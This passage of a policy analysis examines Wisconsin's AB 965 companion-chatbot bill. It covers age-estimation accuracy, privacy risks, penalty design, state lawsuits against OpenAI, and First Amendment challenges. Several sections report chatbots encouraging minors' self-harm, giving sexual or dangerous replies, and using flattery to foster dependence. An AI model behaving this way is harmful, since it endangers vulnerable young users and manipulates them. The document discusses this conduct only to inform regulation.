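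An average error of two or three years makes a strict cut-off at 18 unreliable, because many 17-year-olds will appear to be 19. Services therefore use a higher threshold, much as a shop may ask for identification from anyone who looks under 25. Anyone who appears younger than the threshold needs another check. Raising the threshold keeps out more minors but also sends more adults to the second check.

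With an age threshold of 22, an algorithm from the developer Regula passed 2.1 percent of minors and stopped 6.9 percent of adults, by NIST's weighted measures. Raising the threshold to 25 reduced the share of minors who passed to 0.3 percent but increased the share of adults stopped to 12.6 percent. The choice of software matters at least as much as the threshold. The weakest algorithm in the evaluation passed half of the minors at a threshold of 22.

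These tests used still photographs and excluded disguises, cosmetics and other attempts to fool the camera. Most of the results described here, including Regula's two pairs of rates, come from photographs taken in immigration offices, which are of better quality than a typical selfie. Regula's average error for people aged 18 to 24 was 2.2 years on those photographs and 2.6 years on webcam pictures taken at border crossings.

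Error rates also vary between groups. At a threshold of 25, Regula's algorithm passed about 7 percent of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa, compared with 0.3 percent of boys of the same age and origin. A law that accepts one overall error rate could leave some groups of children much less protected than others. NIST has since added algorithms from Yoti and Privately, but Regula still ranked first in the geographical comparison, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*.

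The Australian trial tested systems on live participants, many of them school pupils. The Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings* says the trial covered more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors, and calls age assurance effective, practical and achievable. The best facial systems misjudged age by an average of 1.3 to 1.5 years.

The results at a strict cut-off were much worse. When the systems had to judge whether users were at least 16, those from six providers wrongly accepted 73 percent of 15-year-olds and 25 percent of children under 13. Those figures exclude two providers that performed worse. The systems also rejected 13.9 percent of 16-year-olds according to the table of results, although the accompanying text gives 8.5 percent.

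The Age Check Certification Scheme says that expecting age estimation to enforce an exact age without a margin is a fundamental misunderstanding. For an 18+ service, it gives the example of accepting people who appear to be at least 21, rejecting those who appear to be under 15 and giving everyone in between a further check. In Wisconsin, this would require most adults aged 18 to 20 to prove their age in some other way.

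### How many adults a check would stop

Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot has a million users, 10 percent of whom are minors, and that a classifier correctly flags 90 percent of the minors and wrongly flags 5 percent of the adults. It would flag 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, and miss 10,000 minors. One in three flagged users would be an adult, even though the classifier is right about 95 percent of adults, because the service has nine adults for every minor.

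The table repeats the calculation with NIST's published rates for Regula's algorithm.

| Check | Minors flagged | Minors missed | Adults flagged | Adults among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative classifier | 90,000 | 10,000 | 45,000 | 33% |
| Regula, threshold 22 | 97,900 | 2,100 | 62,100 | 39% |
| Regula, threshold 25 | 99,700 | 300 | 113,400 | 53% |

At the higher threshold, the service misses very few minors, but most of the people it flags are adults. The proportion of adults depends heavily on what share of users are minors. If 30 percent of users were minors, adults would make up only about 11 percent of the people the illustrative classifier flags.

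The NIST rows probably make the software look better than it would perform on a chatbot. Hanaoka and colleagues gave every age from 18 to 71 equal weight when they calculated how many adults the software stops. On a chatbot with many users in their early twenties, it would stop a larger share of adults. The figures for minors are also weighted averages, which obscure how much more often the software passes older teenagers. At a threshold of 25, the same algorithm passed 2.4 percent of 17-year-olds and 0.1 percent of 14-year-olds.

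A second check corrects many of these mistakes. With a threshold of 22, 840,000 of the million users would pass with a selfie alone, and only 160,000 would be asked for a document. A system like OpenAI's requires even less from users, because it predicts age first and only those who dispute the result need to send a selfie. But every second check also gives a minor another chance to pass as an adult.

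### Breaches and methods that keep little data

The coalition letter against the federal CHAT Act, reproduced in R Street Institute's *Coalition outlines concerns over the Children Harmed by AI Technology (CHAT) Act* (2025), explains the privacy objection more fully than the reports of the Wisconsin hearing do. The coalition argues that age verification requires users to hand over identity documents or facial scans, which are then stored in large databases that criminals can steal. The CHAT Act also required parental consent, so a parent would have to prove both their identity and their relationship to the child.

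The breaches at Outabox and AU10TIX show that companies handling faces and identity documents do lose data, though Outabox sold facial recognition to in-person businesses. The letter cites TeaOnHer, an app on which men shared stories about dating. TechCrunch journalists took about 10 minutes to find exposed records with links to users' selfies and photographs of their driving licences. The letter uses this to warn about small developers, which often lack the money and skill to protect such data. Small developers also make many companion apps.

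A breach at Discord, a messaging service, is closer to what Wisconsin's critics feared. In October 2025 Discord disclosed that attackers had compromised an outside customer-service provider and might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' government identity documents. The provider used those photographs to review appeals about users' ages. Adults who are wrongly flagged, like the 45,000 in the illustrative example, are likely to make such appeals. A company can therefore advertise an age check that needs no documents and still accumulate them from users who appeal its mistakes.

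The objection is weaker against methods that never create such a collection. A company called Privately, which took part in the Australian trial, estimates age entirely on the user's device and neither sends nor stores the image elsewhere. Most providers in the trial either worked on the device or processed the image temporarily without keeping it. A thief who broke into such a service could learn that someone had passed a check, but would find no stored faces. The critics' concern for young people applies more to face scans of all users than to document checks, which mostly expose adults because a child has no reason to send in proof of being a child.

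Predicting users' ages from their behaviour may require no new document or photograph, but it carries a different risk because it gives the company another reason to analyse what people discuss with a chatbot, including their health or marriage.

Some providers have kept more data than necessary because they expected the authorities to want it. Biometric Update's *Private effective age verification is possible* reports that the Australian trial's preliminary findings described companies building tools to let regulators, police or coroners retrace how a person had proved their age. John Pane, chair of Electronic Frontiers Australia, resigned from the trial's advisory board over concerns about its preliminary report and press release, according to the group's *Age Assurance Technology Trial final report released*. The group had alleged that the preliminary report made technology-friendly claims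 that its own evidence partly contradicted.

AB 965 could have created a similar incentive to keep copies of users' licences. An operator facing up to $25,000 per violation would have wanted proof that it had reasonably determined each user's age, and a copy of the licence is the most convincing proof. A drafter can prevent this by stating that a record of the method, date and result is sufficient, and by requiring the operator and its contractors to delete the image immediately. The rule should cover appeals as well as the first check.

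### Whether companies would leave Wisconsin

The warning that companies would stop operating in Wisconsin has some precedent. Pornhub blocked visitors from Utah in 2023 and Texas in 2024 after those states required pornography sites to check ages. In August 2025 the social network Bluesky blocked Mississippi, where a new law required it to verify every user's age, saying its small team lacked the resources to comply. Larger social networks stayed in Mississippi, and in Britain Bluesky introduced age checks instead of leaving.

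Chatbot companies have mostly restricted minors rather than everyone in a particular place. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s but kept it for adults. OpenAI introduced age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026, shortly before the Wisconsin hearing, though no Wisconsin law required it. A company that already estimates its users' ages would have little reason to leave the state over the cost of estimating them. Bluesky's decision suggests that the threat to leave was more credible for small companies, which might have had to pay another company to check every user's age.

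The six conditions gave companies a stronger reason to withdraw than the age checks did, but only from serving minors. An operator that doubted its chatbot could ever be "not foreseeably capable" of harm could keep serving users it had determined to be adults and exclude everyone else. Industry groups also raise the threat of complete withdrawal in other states. Testifying in May 2026 against Illinois's companion bill, SB 316, NetChoice (2026) predicted that the bill would lead to either widespread noncompliance or the withdrawal of AI services from the state. It blamed the bill's liability and enforcement provisions as well as its knowledge standard.

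Users can also get around age checks with a VPN, which hides their location. A Wisconsin teenager could use one to appear to be in a state with no such law. The coalition letter reports that Proton VPN's new registrations rose by 1,400 percent in the days after Britain's age-check rules took effect. That figure does not show how many of the new users were children, since adults may also use a VPN to avoid sending a selfie to someone they don't know.

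### Knowledge standards elsewhere

According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), California's SB 243 imposes special duties when an operator "knows" that a user is a minor. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, proposed a bill in 2026 to clarify that this means actual knowledge, according to the California Assembly's *SB 300*. The standard is easy for companies to follow and requires no new data, but it gives them a reason not to find out which users are minors. An operator might avoid running an age-prediction system, because a lawyer for an injured child could argue that a prediction of "under 18" gave the operator actual knowledge.

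The Illinois bill uses a constructive knowledge standard. As NetChoice describes it, the bill would treat a company as knowing that a user is a minor if any information it has, marketing inference it draws or age it assigns indicates this. A company could not sell advertisers access to an audience of high-school students and then deny knowing that those users were young. NetChoice argues that the standard would push companies to collect more data. But by NetChoice's own description, liability depends on information the company has, so a company that collects very little would face less legal risk. AB 965's 2027 rule would have created a stronger incentive to collect data, because having no information was no defence.

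California's SB 1119, which became Adam's Law, took another approach at the committee stage. According to the Legislature's analysis, the bill included a duty to verify ages in line with the state's Digital Age Assurance Act, under which operating systems and app stores send age signals to developers. A developer that receives a signal counts as having actual knowledge of the user's age range, even if it deliberately ignores the signal. Developers therefore gain nothing by ignoring signals, and each chatbot company doesn't have to collect documents itself. However, the act relies on the age entered during account setup on the device, so a child who sets up a device alone can lie about their age.

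Wisconsin's drafters could combine the stronger parts of these rules. Operators would have to act on age signals and on information they already use for other purposes, and run an age check that collects little data where a mistake could do serious harm. The statute or a state agency would have to specify acceptable methods or maximum error rates, including rates for 16- and 17-year-olds, so that operators would know in advance what a reasonable determination of age requires.

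The bill could also apply some of its restrictions to users of all ages. California's crisis protocol covers adults as well as children, and a ban on encouraging suicide could do the same. Operators could then comply with the ban without asking anyone's age, and it would still protect a 16-year-old who passed as an adult. Age checks would be necessary only for restrictions that adults might reasonably want lifted, such as the one on sexually explicit conversation.

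## Choosing the penalties and who may sue

AB 965 would have let both the state and injured families bring civil suits against an operator. The state could have sought up to $25,000 per violation, but the official analysis does not define a violation, so the total for the same conduct could have ranged from $25,000 to more than $1 billion. One lobbying group objected that Wisconsin's legal limit on punitive damages would not apply to the families' suits, but it probably would have.

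### The state's case and the family's case

The Department of Agriculture, Trade and Consumer Protection and the Department of Justice could both have investigated operators, according to the official analysis on BillTrack50. They could have sought forfeitures, an injunction, court costs and reasonable attorney fees without having to show that any child had been harmed. Against a very large company, an injunction may have been more effective than forfeitures, because a court can order a company to change a chatbot or withhold it from children, however many violations there were.

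A family suing for compensation and punitive damages would have had to prove that a violation caused a child actual harm. A family that won could also have recovered its costs and attorney fees. Proving that the violation caused the harm would often have been the hardest part, as proving causation is in the lawsuits families have already filed.

Wisconsin Public Radio reported that Kouri Marshall argued the bill could "criminalize" classroom tools. That word appears in the station's paraphrase. In the sentence it quoted, Marshall said only that a maths tutor "could fall under this law", which is a claim about what the bill covers. Wisconsin's criminal code defines a crime as conduct punishable by a fine, imprisonment or both, and excludes conduct punishable only by a forfeiture, according to FindLaw's *Wisconsin Statutes Crimes (Ch. 938 to 951) § 939.12. Crime defined* (2025). Speeding tickets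 are a common example of forfeitures. Grieve Law's *Forfeiture Violations in Wisconsin Penalties, Fines, & your record*, a law firm's guide, explains that "fine" in Wisconsin law refers only to criminal cases. CWB Radio was therefore wrong to report that operators would be "fined $25,000 for each violation", because the penalty was a forfeiture and $25,000 was the maximum.

That maximum was still large for a forfeiture. Class A, the highest of Wisconsin's five general classes of forfeiture, has a maximum of $10,000, according to Grieve Law.

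### What counts as one violation

If a chatbot gave Wisconsin children two forbidden replies a day, as in the earlier example, it would give 730 in a year. At $25,000 each, the operator would owe at most $18.25 million.

AB 965 prohibited making a companion chatbot available to a child unless safety measures made it "not foreseeably capable" of the listed conduct. Under that wording, the violation is offering the chatbot, and a harmful reply is evidence of a violation rather than a violation itself. A court could count one violation for each child who had access, or it could treat the release of an unsafe chatbot as a single violation, however many children use it.

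The table compares these readings for two hypothetical services. The large one has 50,000 Wisconsin children as users and 200,000 conversations a day, and the small one has 500 children and 2,000 conversations a day. Each gives a forbidden reply once in every 100,000 conversations.

| Unit counted | Large service, maximum for a year | Small service, maximum for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Each forbidden reply | $18.25 million (730 replies) | $175,000 (7 replies) |
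| Each child with access | $1.25 billion (50,000 children) | $12.5 million (500 children) |
| Each product | $25,000 | $25,000 |

The analysis does not settle which reading is right. The phrase "available to a child" favours counting children, which is also the reading most likely to drive a small company out of the market. Counting products would make the forfeiture trivial for any company of OpenAI's size. Because $25,000 is a maximum, a judge could set a lower amount even under the harshest reading. At $100 per child, the large service would pay $5 million. But an operator deciding whether to serve Wisconsin could not have known what amount a judge would choose, and the state could have used the billion-dollar figure to press for a settlement.

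Drafters can avoid this by specifying the unit to which the penalty applies. The Wisconsin Legislature's *AB895*, a 2023 bill on online censorship, set damages of at least $75,000 "for each intentional act" that it prohibited. A chatbot bill could count each child who received a forbidden reply, and also each day that an operator kept offering the chatbot after learning of a fault. At $25,000 a day, a company that took 30 days to fix a known fault would owe up to $750,000 for the delay. The daily penalty would give the company a reason to fix the fault quickly, which a penalty based on the number of users does not.

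### Punitive damages and Wisconsin's cap

The Wisconsin Civil Justice Council, which lobbies to limit civil liability, registered against AB 965 on 3 February, the day before the hearing. In its comment in the state's lobbying register, *Legislative Efforts*, the council objected to punitive damages "untethered to current law which defines and caps punitive damages". It also opposed creating a new right to sue and said awards of attorney fees would encourage and prolong litigation. The council opposes such rights in general. In its review of the 2023–24 session, it said it had defeated every bill creating one or had got the right removed.

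Section 895.043 of the Wisconsin Statutes caps punitive damages at twice the plaintiff's compensatory damages or $200,000, whichever is greater. The state had no such limit before 2011, according to Hinshaw's *Wisconsin Modifies Toxic Tort Litigation Law* (2011), a law firm's notice. Juries sometimes award more than $200,000 in punitive damages in ordinary disputes. Hawkins (2021), in *Punitive Damage*, describes a quarrel between neighbours over a strip of land in which the jury awarded $250,000 and the trial court cut the sum to $200,000.

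Suppose a chatbot encouraged a 15-year-old to harm herself and she spent several weeks in the hospital. A jury awards $150,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages. The cap reduces the punitive award to $300,000, twice the compensation, because that is more than $200,000. The family receives $450,000 with the cap and $2.15 million without it, plus attorney fees in either case. If the compensation were $20,000, the $200,000 limit would apply and the family could receive up to $220,000.

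Two limits might apply if the child died. In wrongful death cases, Wisconsin allows at most $500,000 for the loss of a minor's society and companionship, according to the Wisconsin Legislature. In *Lorbiecki v. Pabst Brewing Co.* (2024), the state's Court of Appeals held that courts must apply any such cap before doubling the compensation to set the limit on punitive damages. If a jury valued the parents' loss at $3 million and they recovered nothing else, the court would reduce that to $500,000 and allow at most $1 million more in punitive damages.

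AB 965 would probably not have changed any of this. Section 895.043 lists the statutes exempt from its rules, and the list does not include section 100.80, which AB 965 would have created. The bill's title, as given by the Wisconsin Legislature, mentions only the creation of section 100.80, not an amendment to the cap. The council could argue that a newer, more specific statute that grants punitive damages without mentioning a limit overrides the general one. A court might accept that, but drafters can lift a cap explicitly. A sexual extortion bill from the same session provided that no cap on wrongful death damages would apply, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. A sentence in AB 965 making punitive damages subject to section 895.043 would have answered the objection.

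Even without a cap, the law would have limited punitive damages. The US Constitution's due process guarantee forbids grossly excessive awards, and Wisconsin courts compare a punitive award with the harm done and with the penalties for similar misconduct. A family would also have had to show that the operator acted maliciously or in "intentional disregard" of the child's rights. In *Wischer v. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries America* (2005), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that intentional disregard includes acting with the knowledge that one's conduct is substantially certain to disregard someone's rights, even without intent to injure.

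That standard could work against careful companies. An operator whose tests predict two forbidden replies a day knows that some child will receive them, even if it doesn't know which child. The court in *Wischer* also held that the conduct need not target the particular plaintiff. The operator would answer that it did not act with disregard, because it was working to prevent those replies. To encourage companies to keep testing, a drafter could rule out punitive damages for an operator that had looked for the fault and corrected it promptly.

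### Whether families need their own claim

The usual reply to the council is that the state may never sue. AB 965 allowed the two departments to investigate but did not require them to, and a forfeiture would not have compensated the child. OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT* makes the same point about compensation in a Florida suit, where the civil penalties go to the state and harmed users have no fund to apply to.

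Families have also sued sooner than governments. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the first suit by a state followed in June 2026. The Raines' case shows that families can sue without a law like AB 965, which weakens the claim that they would otherwise have no remedy. The bill would have added a statutory duty, so that a family would not have to persuade a court that one existed, and payment of the family's legal fees. Those fees matter a good deal when a family can prove only $20,000 in therapy bills and is suing one of the richest companies in the world.

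The industry group NetChoice (2026), testifying in April against a Minnesota chatbot bill, argued that the combination of vague standards, strict liability and fee awards would pressure companies, particularly small ones, to settle even meritless claims. Wisconsin already has a partial safeguard, because section 895.044 lets a court charge costs and fees to a party or lawyer who sues in bad faith or without any reasonable basis. But this would not stop weak claims that a lawyer could reasonably argue, and AB 965's condition on validating a child's beliefs would have made many claims arguable. Drafters could let families sue only over the clearest conditions, such as those on self-harm and sexual content, and leave the state to enforce the others.

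Another option is to let the state collect money for families. A Wisconsin bill on social media, also summarised by BillTrack50, set a lower maximum forfeiture of $5,000 per violation. But it let the state obtain restitution for anyone who had suffered a loss and make the company give up money it received through the violation. The analysis of the chatbot bill includes neither remedy. Restitution would help families who could not face bringing their own lawsuit, but only if the state chose to sue.

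### Enforcement in other states

Most chatbot proposals rely on the state's attorney general and civil penalties, according to *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026), a comparison of state and federal measures as of February. A significant minority add a private right of action, including measures in California, New York and Washington. A Tennessee proposal would have made some conduct a Class A felony.

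Leaving enforcement to the attorney general alone removes the pressure to settle that NetChoice describes, and one office can apply an unclear rule more consistently than many private lawyers. But enforcement then depends entirely on that office's priorities and budget. A legislature choosing this design should at least require the office to publish the complaints it receives and what it did about them, so voters can tell whether it is enforcing the law.

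California's SB 243 lets injured users sue. They can obtain an injunction, attorney fees and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A child with $150,000 in hospital bills would recover that amount. The fixed sum helps a child whose distress is real but hard to value in dollars, who could recover $1,000 for a single violation even with no bills. The company can predict its liability better than under punitive damages, though again only if it knows what counts as a violation. If 50,000 users each proved an injury from one violation, the company would owe them at least $50 million.

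A right to cure gives a company time to fix a violation before the state can penalise it. One version of New Hampshire's failed SB 263 included this right and let only the attorney general enforce the bill, according to Citizens Count. The right suits chatbots in one respect, because no developer can prevent every bad reply but most can correct a fault once someone points it out. However, the company would get only a warning after the first child is harmed, and a company that expects a warning has less reason to look for faults itself. A right to cure therefore makes more sense for late reports or excessive flattery than for encouraging suicide.

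### Relying on existing consumer law

A legislature could also pass no new law and let the attorney general sue under existing laws against deceiving consumers. Eight states tried this approach on 14 October 2026, when Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states coordinated the suits and that the complaints share long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed without basis that ChatGPT was safe. They also cite ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company set out to make users dependent, and allege that it collected children's data without proper consent.

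The plaintiffs in these suits did not have to prove that ChatGPT was a companion chatbot, because a company can deceive parents about any product. AB 965's definition might not have covered ChatGPT. The possible penalties are also higher than Wisconsin's, at up to $50,000 per violation according to Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026).

The states had a recent success to copy. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a Platformer article, reports that a New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties on Meta for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children, and that a judge later ordered another $567 million in relief. The $942 million total is more than 50 times the $18.25 million that AB 965 would have allowed in the example of 730 replies, though New Mexico has far fewer people than Wisconsin. In August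 2026 Meta also agreed to settle claims by nearly every state for up to $18 billion.

OpenAI denies that it neglected safety. It told reporters that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections". *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports the company's figure for teenagers' average use of ChatGPT, which is under 15 minutes a day. The suits show that a state can bring such a case without a chatbot law, but they are still pending, so it is not yet clear whether a state can win one.

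A suit for deception depends on what the company told the public, so it works best against a company that advertised its product as safe for families. An app that openly sells simulated romance and promises nothing about safety would be harder to sue on this basis. Florida's June suit combines a claim under its deceptive practices law with claims of negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. For those additional claims, the state must persuade a court that old doctrines apply to a chatbot, a question that a statute would settle in advance.

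Such cases are also slow. States sued Meta in 2023 and settled in 2026, when a child who was 14 at the start would have been nearly an adult. A settlement also binds only the company that signs it. In its reply to the eight states, OpenAI asked for policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company", which is an argument for legislation, though not necessarily for a bill like AB 965.

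More states have sued since. Texas sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 23 October, also under consumer protection law, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. California's attorney general sued in November, alleging deception and public nuisance, Scripps News reported in *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Oregon sued the next day, according to Campbell (2026) in *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*. California and Nebraska had both enacted chatbot laws by then but still sued under general law. Wisconsin could likewise use its consumer law against false promises about safety and write a chatbot statute to cover operators that make no such promises.

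## Checking the bill against the First Amendment and federal law

A court would probably have agreed with the coalition letter that AB 965 regulated speech, and would then have struck down or narrowed parts of it. The condition on sexually explicit material was the most likely to survive, and the condition on validating a child's beliefs was the least likely. Federal statutes were a smaller obstacle. Congress had not overridden state chatbot laws when the committee met, and the statute that shields websites from suits over their users' posts probably doesn't cover text generated by a company's own software.

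Before the law took effect, a trade group would probably have used the letter's argument to ask a federal court for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops a state from enforcing a law while the case continues. The judge would have asked whether the law restricted speech, whether it did so because of the speech's content, and whether the state's reasons were strong enough. If the group had won the case, federal law would usually have required Wisconsin to pay the group's legal fees.

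### Whether a chatbot's replies are speech

The best-known ruling comes from Megan Garcia's lawsuit over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal trial court in Orlando refused to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. She accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech, much as a beer seller was once allowed to assert the rights of customers whom a state had barred from buying it. She noted that the chatbot itself is not a person and has no constitutional rights.

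The company still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech. It compared its characters to those in video games and its conversations to those on social media, both of which the First Amendment protects. Conway said the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". She said it depended on whether the output expressed something, relying on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about social media. Barrett suggested that a platform makes an expressive choice when it programs an algorithm to remove a particular view, but perhaps not when it leaves the decision to a language model.

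Conway concluded that she was not prepared to call the output speech "at this stage". *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, singles out that qualifier. The free-speech group FIRE calls her First Amendment analysis cursory on its page about the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The parties settled in January 2026, before an appeals court could review the ruling. Even if upheld, it would not have bound a Wisconsin judge.

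FIRE argues that the First Amendment protects communication even when software generates the reply. This argument is harder to rebut when it rests on the listener's interest in receiving ideas. A pupil who asks a chatbot about the Civil War receives ideas just as she would from an encyclopaedia, and if the reply were not speech, a state could forbid chatbots to criticise the governor. The counterargument is that no employee chooses or even reads most replies, and a company rarely wants to claim the worst of them as its own message.

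A later ruling on social media gives states some help. In August 2026, a California judge refused to block SB 976, the state's law on addictive feeds, holding that a personalised feed for minors is a "mirror" of the user's own interests and not free speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). But a feed arranges posts that other people wrote, while a chatbot composes sentences, so most courts will probably treat at least the chatbot's ordinary conversation as speech.

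### Whether the bill turned on content

The Supreme Court held in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) that a law is content-based if it applies to speech because of its topic or message. Most of AB 965's conditions fit that description, because an official would have to read what a chatbot wrote to tell whether it had encouraged drinking or described sex. Several conditions also allowed one viewpoint and forbade the opposite one, which makes courts especially suspicious of a law. For example, a chatbot could urge a child to see a counsellor but could not discourage her from doing so.

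The definition had the same problem, because whether the bill covered a chatbot depended partly on what it talked about, namely emotions and personal matters. Wisconsin could have answered that the bill used these features to identify a kind of product, and that the state did not disapprove of emotional questions as such. That answer would have been stronger if the bill had required only, say, a limit on session length.

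Courts generally apply strict scrutiny to content-based laws, and few laws survive it. The state must show a compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to serve it, which usually means that no less restrictive measure would work as well. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to content-neutral laws, which must advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Rules on commercial speech, such as advertising, face a similar test. If a law regulates only conduct, the state usually needs no more than a rational reason for it.

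The choice of test would have mattered most. Protecting children from suicide is a compelling interest, so the dispute would have been about whether the bill was tailored closely enough to it. Under strict scrutiny, the coalition's remark about trusting parents, which Wisconsin Public Radio reported, would have become a legal argument, because parental controls are a less restrictive alternative. Wisconsin could have replied that parents can't set limits on chatbots they don't know their teenager uses, citing Pew's finding that only about half of parents said their teenager used them.

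### Violent games and pornography

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court voted seven to two to strike down a California law that banned the sale or rental of violent video games to minors. Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion held that video games are speech even though they are interactive, and that a state cannot create a new category of speech that is unprotected only for children. CCIA's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Veto Request* (2025) cited *Brown* against the California bill that Wisconsin copied, and argued that minors' rights are even stronger at 16 and 17.

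California lost partly because it could not show the Court a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors. Its studies showed only correlations, and the small effects they found also appeared for cartoons. The research on companion chatbots has some of the same weaknesses, since the better experiments tested adults and the surveys of teenagers cannot separate cause from effect. The Court also thought the industry's voluntary ratings already gave parents most of the help they needed, and it doubted that a state may punish companies for speaking to children "just in case their parents disapprove of that speech". The R Street Institute quoted that passage to Wisconsin legislators in its testimony on the app-store bill AB 962.

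In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), by contrast, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that required websites to verify users' ages if more than a third of their content was sexual material harmful to minors. The vote was six to three, and the Court applied intermediate scrutiny. Minors have no right to see such material, so a state may keep them from it, and the Court considered the burden on adults of proving their age incidental to that power.

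*Brown* is the closer precedent for most of AB 965. A conversation about a child's day, or even about wanting a drink, is speech that a minor has a right to receive, and calling the chatbot a companion does not change that. *Free Speech Coalition* applies to the bill's condition on sexually explicit conduct, and it would support an age check limited to explicit conversation. It gives much less support to an age check for every companion chatbot, because adults would have to prove their age to use a product that consists mostly of speech lawful for everyone.

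Wisconsin has an argument that California lacked in *Brown*. Unlike a video game, which gives every player much the same story, a chatbot responds to the troubles an individual child describes, and transcripts show some chatbots responding dangerously. This is closer to the causal evidence the Court demanded, at least for the condition on self-harm. In a separate opinion in *Brown*, Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, warned against assuming that new technology is no different from older technology.

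Federal courts in Wisconsin follow the Seventh Circuit, the appeals court in Chicago. In *American Amusement Machine Association v. Kendrick* (2001), ten years before *Brown*, that court blocked an Indianapolis ordinance that kept minors from playing violent arcade games without a parent. To defend AB 965 in those courts, Wisconsin would have had to show why neither *Kendrick* nor *Brown* decided the case.

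### The Texas app-store law

Texas's App Store Accountability Act, SB 2420, tested how far a state can go in requiring age checks for general software. It makes app stores verify users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app, and it makes developers rate their apps by age. CCIA, whose members include Google, Meta and Apple, called the rating rule "burdensome", according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

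On 23 December 2025, Judge Robert Pitman blocked the act, according to CCIA. The trade group and Students Engaged in Advancing Texas, a students' group, had each sued to challenge it. Pitman applied strict scrutiny and compared the act to a law requiring bookshops to check every customer's age at the door. Opponents of AB 965 therefore had a recent ruling to support their case when the Wisconsin committee met six weeks later.

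The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, soon suspended the ruling. Its 4 June 2026 order in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* let the state enforce the act while the appeal continued. The court reasoned that an app store's listings propose commercial transactions, even for free apps, because users provide their data in exchange, so the act regulated commercial speech at most and faced no more than intermediate scrutiny. A footnote suggested that the act might not regulate speech at all. One of the three judges joined only the sentence granting the state's request, not the reasoning.

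On 6 July the Supreme Court declined to intervene, giving no reasons in its one-sentence order, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Computer & Communications Industry Ass’n v. Paxton* (2026). The foundation and other groups, including Chamber of Progress, whose representative had testified against AB 965, had argued to the Court that the Fifth Circuit was wrong to treat app stores as engaging only in commercial speech. These orders decide who may enforce the act during the lawsuit but do not finally decide whether it is constitutional. CCIA expected an expedited hearing in August.

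The Fifth Circuit's reasoning would help Wisconsin's AB 962 more than AB 965. The court stressed that Texas's app-store act did not target any substantive content. An app-store law such as AB 962 applies to weather apps and romance apps alike, but AB 965 targeted substantive content. An operator could also point out that AB 965 applied to conversations that continued for months after the user downloaded the app.

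The order does make two points that matter for any chatbot law. First, a company that challenges a whole law before anyone has enforced it (a facial challenge) must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. That would be hard to show for the condition on explicit material and easier for the one on validation. Second, a court may protect only the companies that sue and the members of any association that sues for them. A small companion app outside the trade groups might therefore still be bound by a law that OpenAI no longer had to follow.

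Courts disagreed about children's online laws in 2026. In June, the Sixth Circuit upheld Ohio's restrictions on minors' use of social media. Techdirt, the blog for which Masnick and Gellis write, attributed the decision to moral panic. The same month, a judge in Nebraska blocked that state's age-verification and parental-consent rules for social media but left in place a dashboard for parents to monitor a child's account, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026). In July, a Fifth Circuit panel partly upheld a block on another Texas law, which requires companies to filter content for minors. The full court then agreed to rehear the case, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Will Review Texas Content-Filtering Law Ruling*.

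Challenges to laws on generative AI have also begun. In July 2026, xAI sued to block Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which alters photographs to make people appear undressed. A Techdirt article by either Masnick or Gellis condemned such apps but called the law hopelessly overbroad. The suit concerns images rather than conversation, but it may show how far a state can hold a developer responsible for what its model is able to produce, as AB 965 did with its "not foreseeably capable" standard.

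### The six conditions under the test

The condition on sexually explicit conduct rested on the oldest precedent, *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), in which the Supreme Court let states ban selling minors material that is obscene for them, even if adults may buy it. That category excludes works with serious value for minors, such as a health textbook. If AB 965 defined "sexually explicit conduct" without such an exception, it could have covered a frank answer to a 16-year-old's question about contraception. The ban on asking a child for explicit material needed no exception, because no one has a right to ask a child for it.

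Precedents are mixed on whether states can punish encouraging suicide. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), the Minnesota Supreme Court reviewed the conviction of a man who had urged people he met online to kill themselves. It struck down the state's bans on "advising" and "encouraging" suicide because they covered general discussion as well as direct pressure, but upheld the ban on assisting. In 2019, the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of a young woman who had pressed her boyfriend to go through with his suicide.

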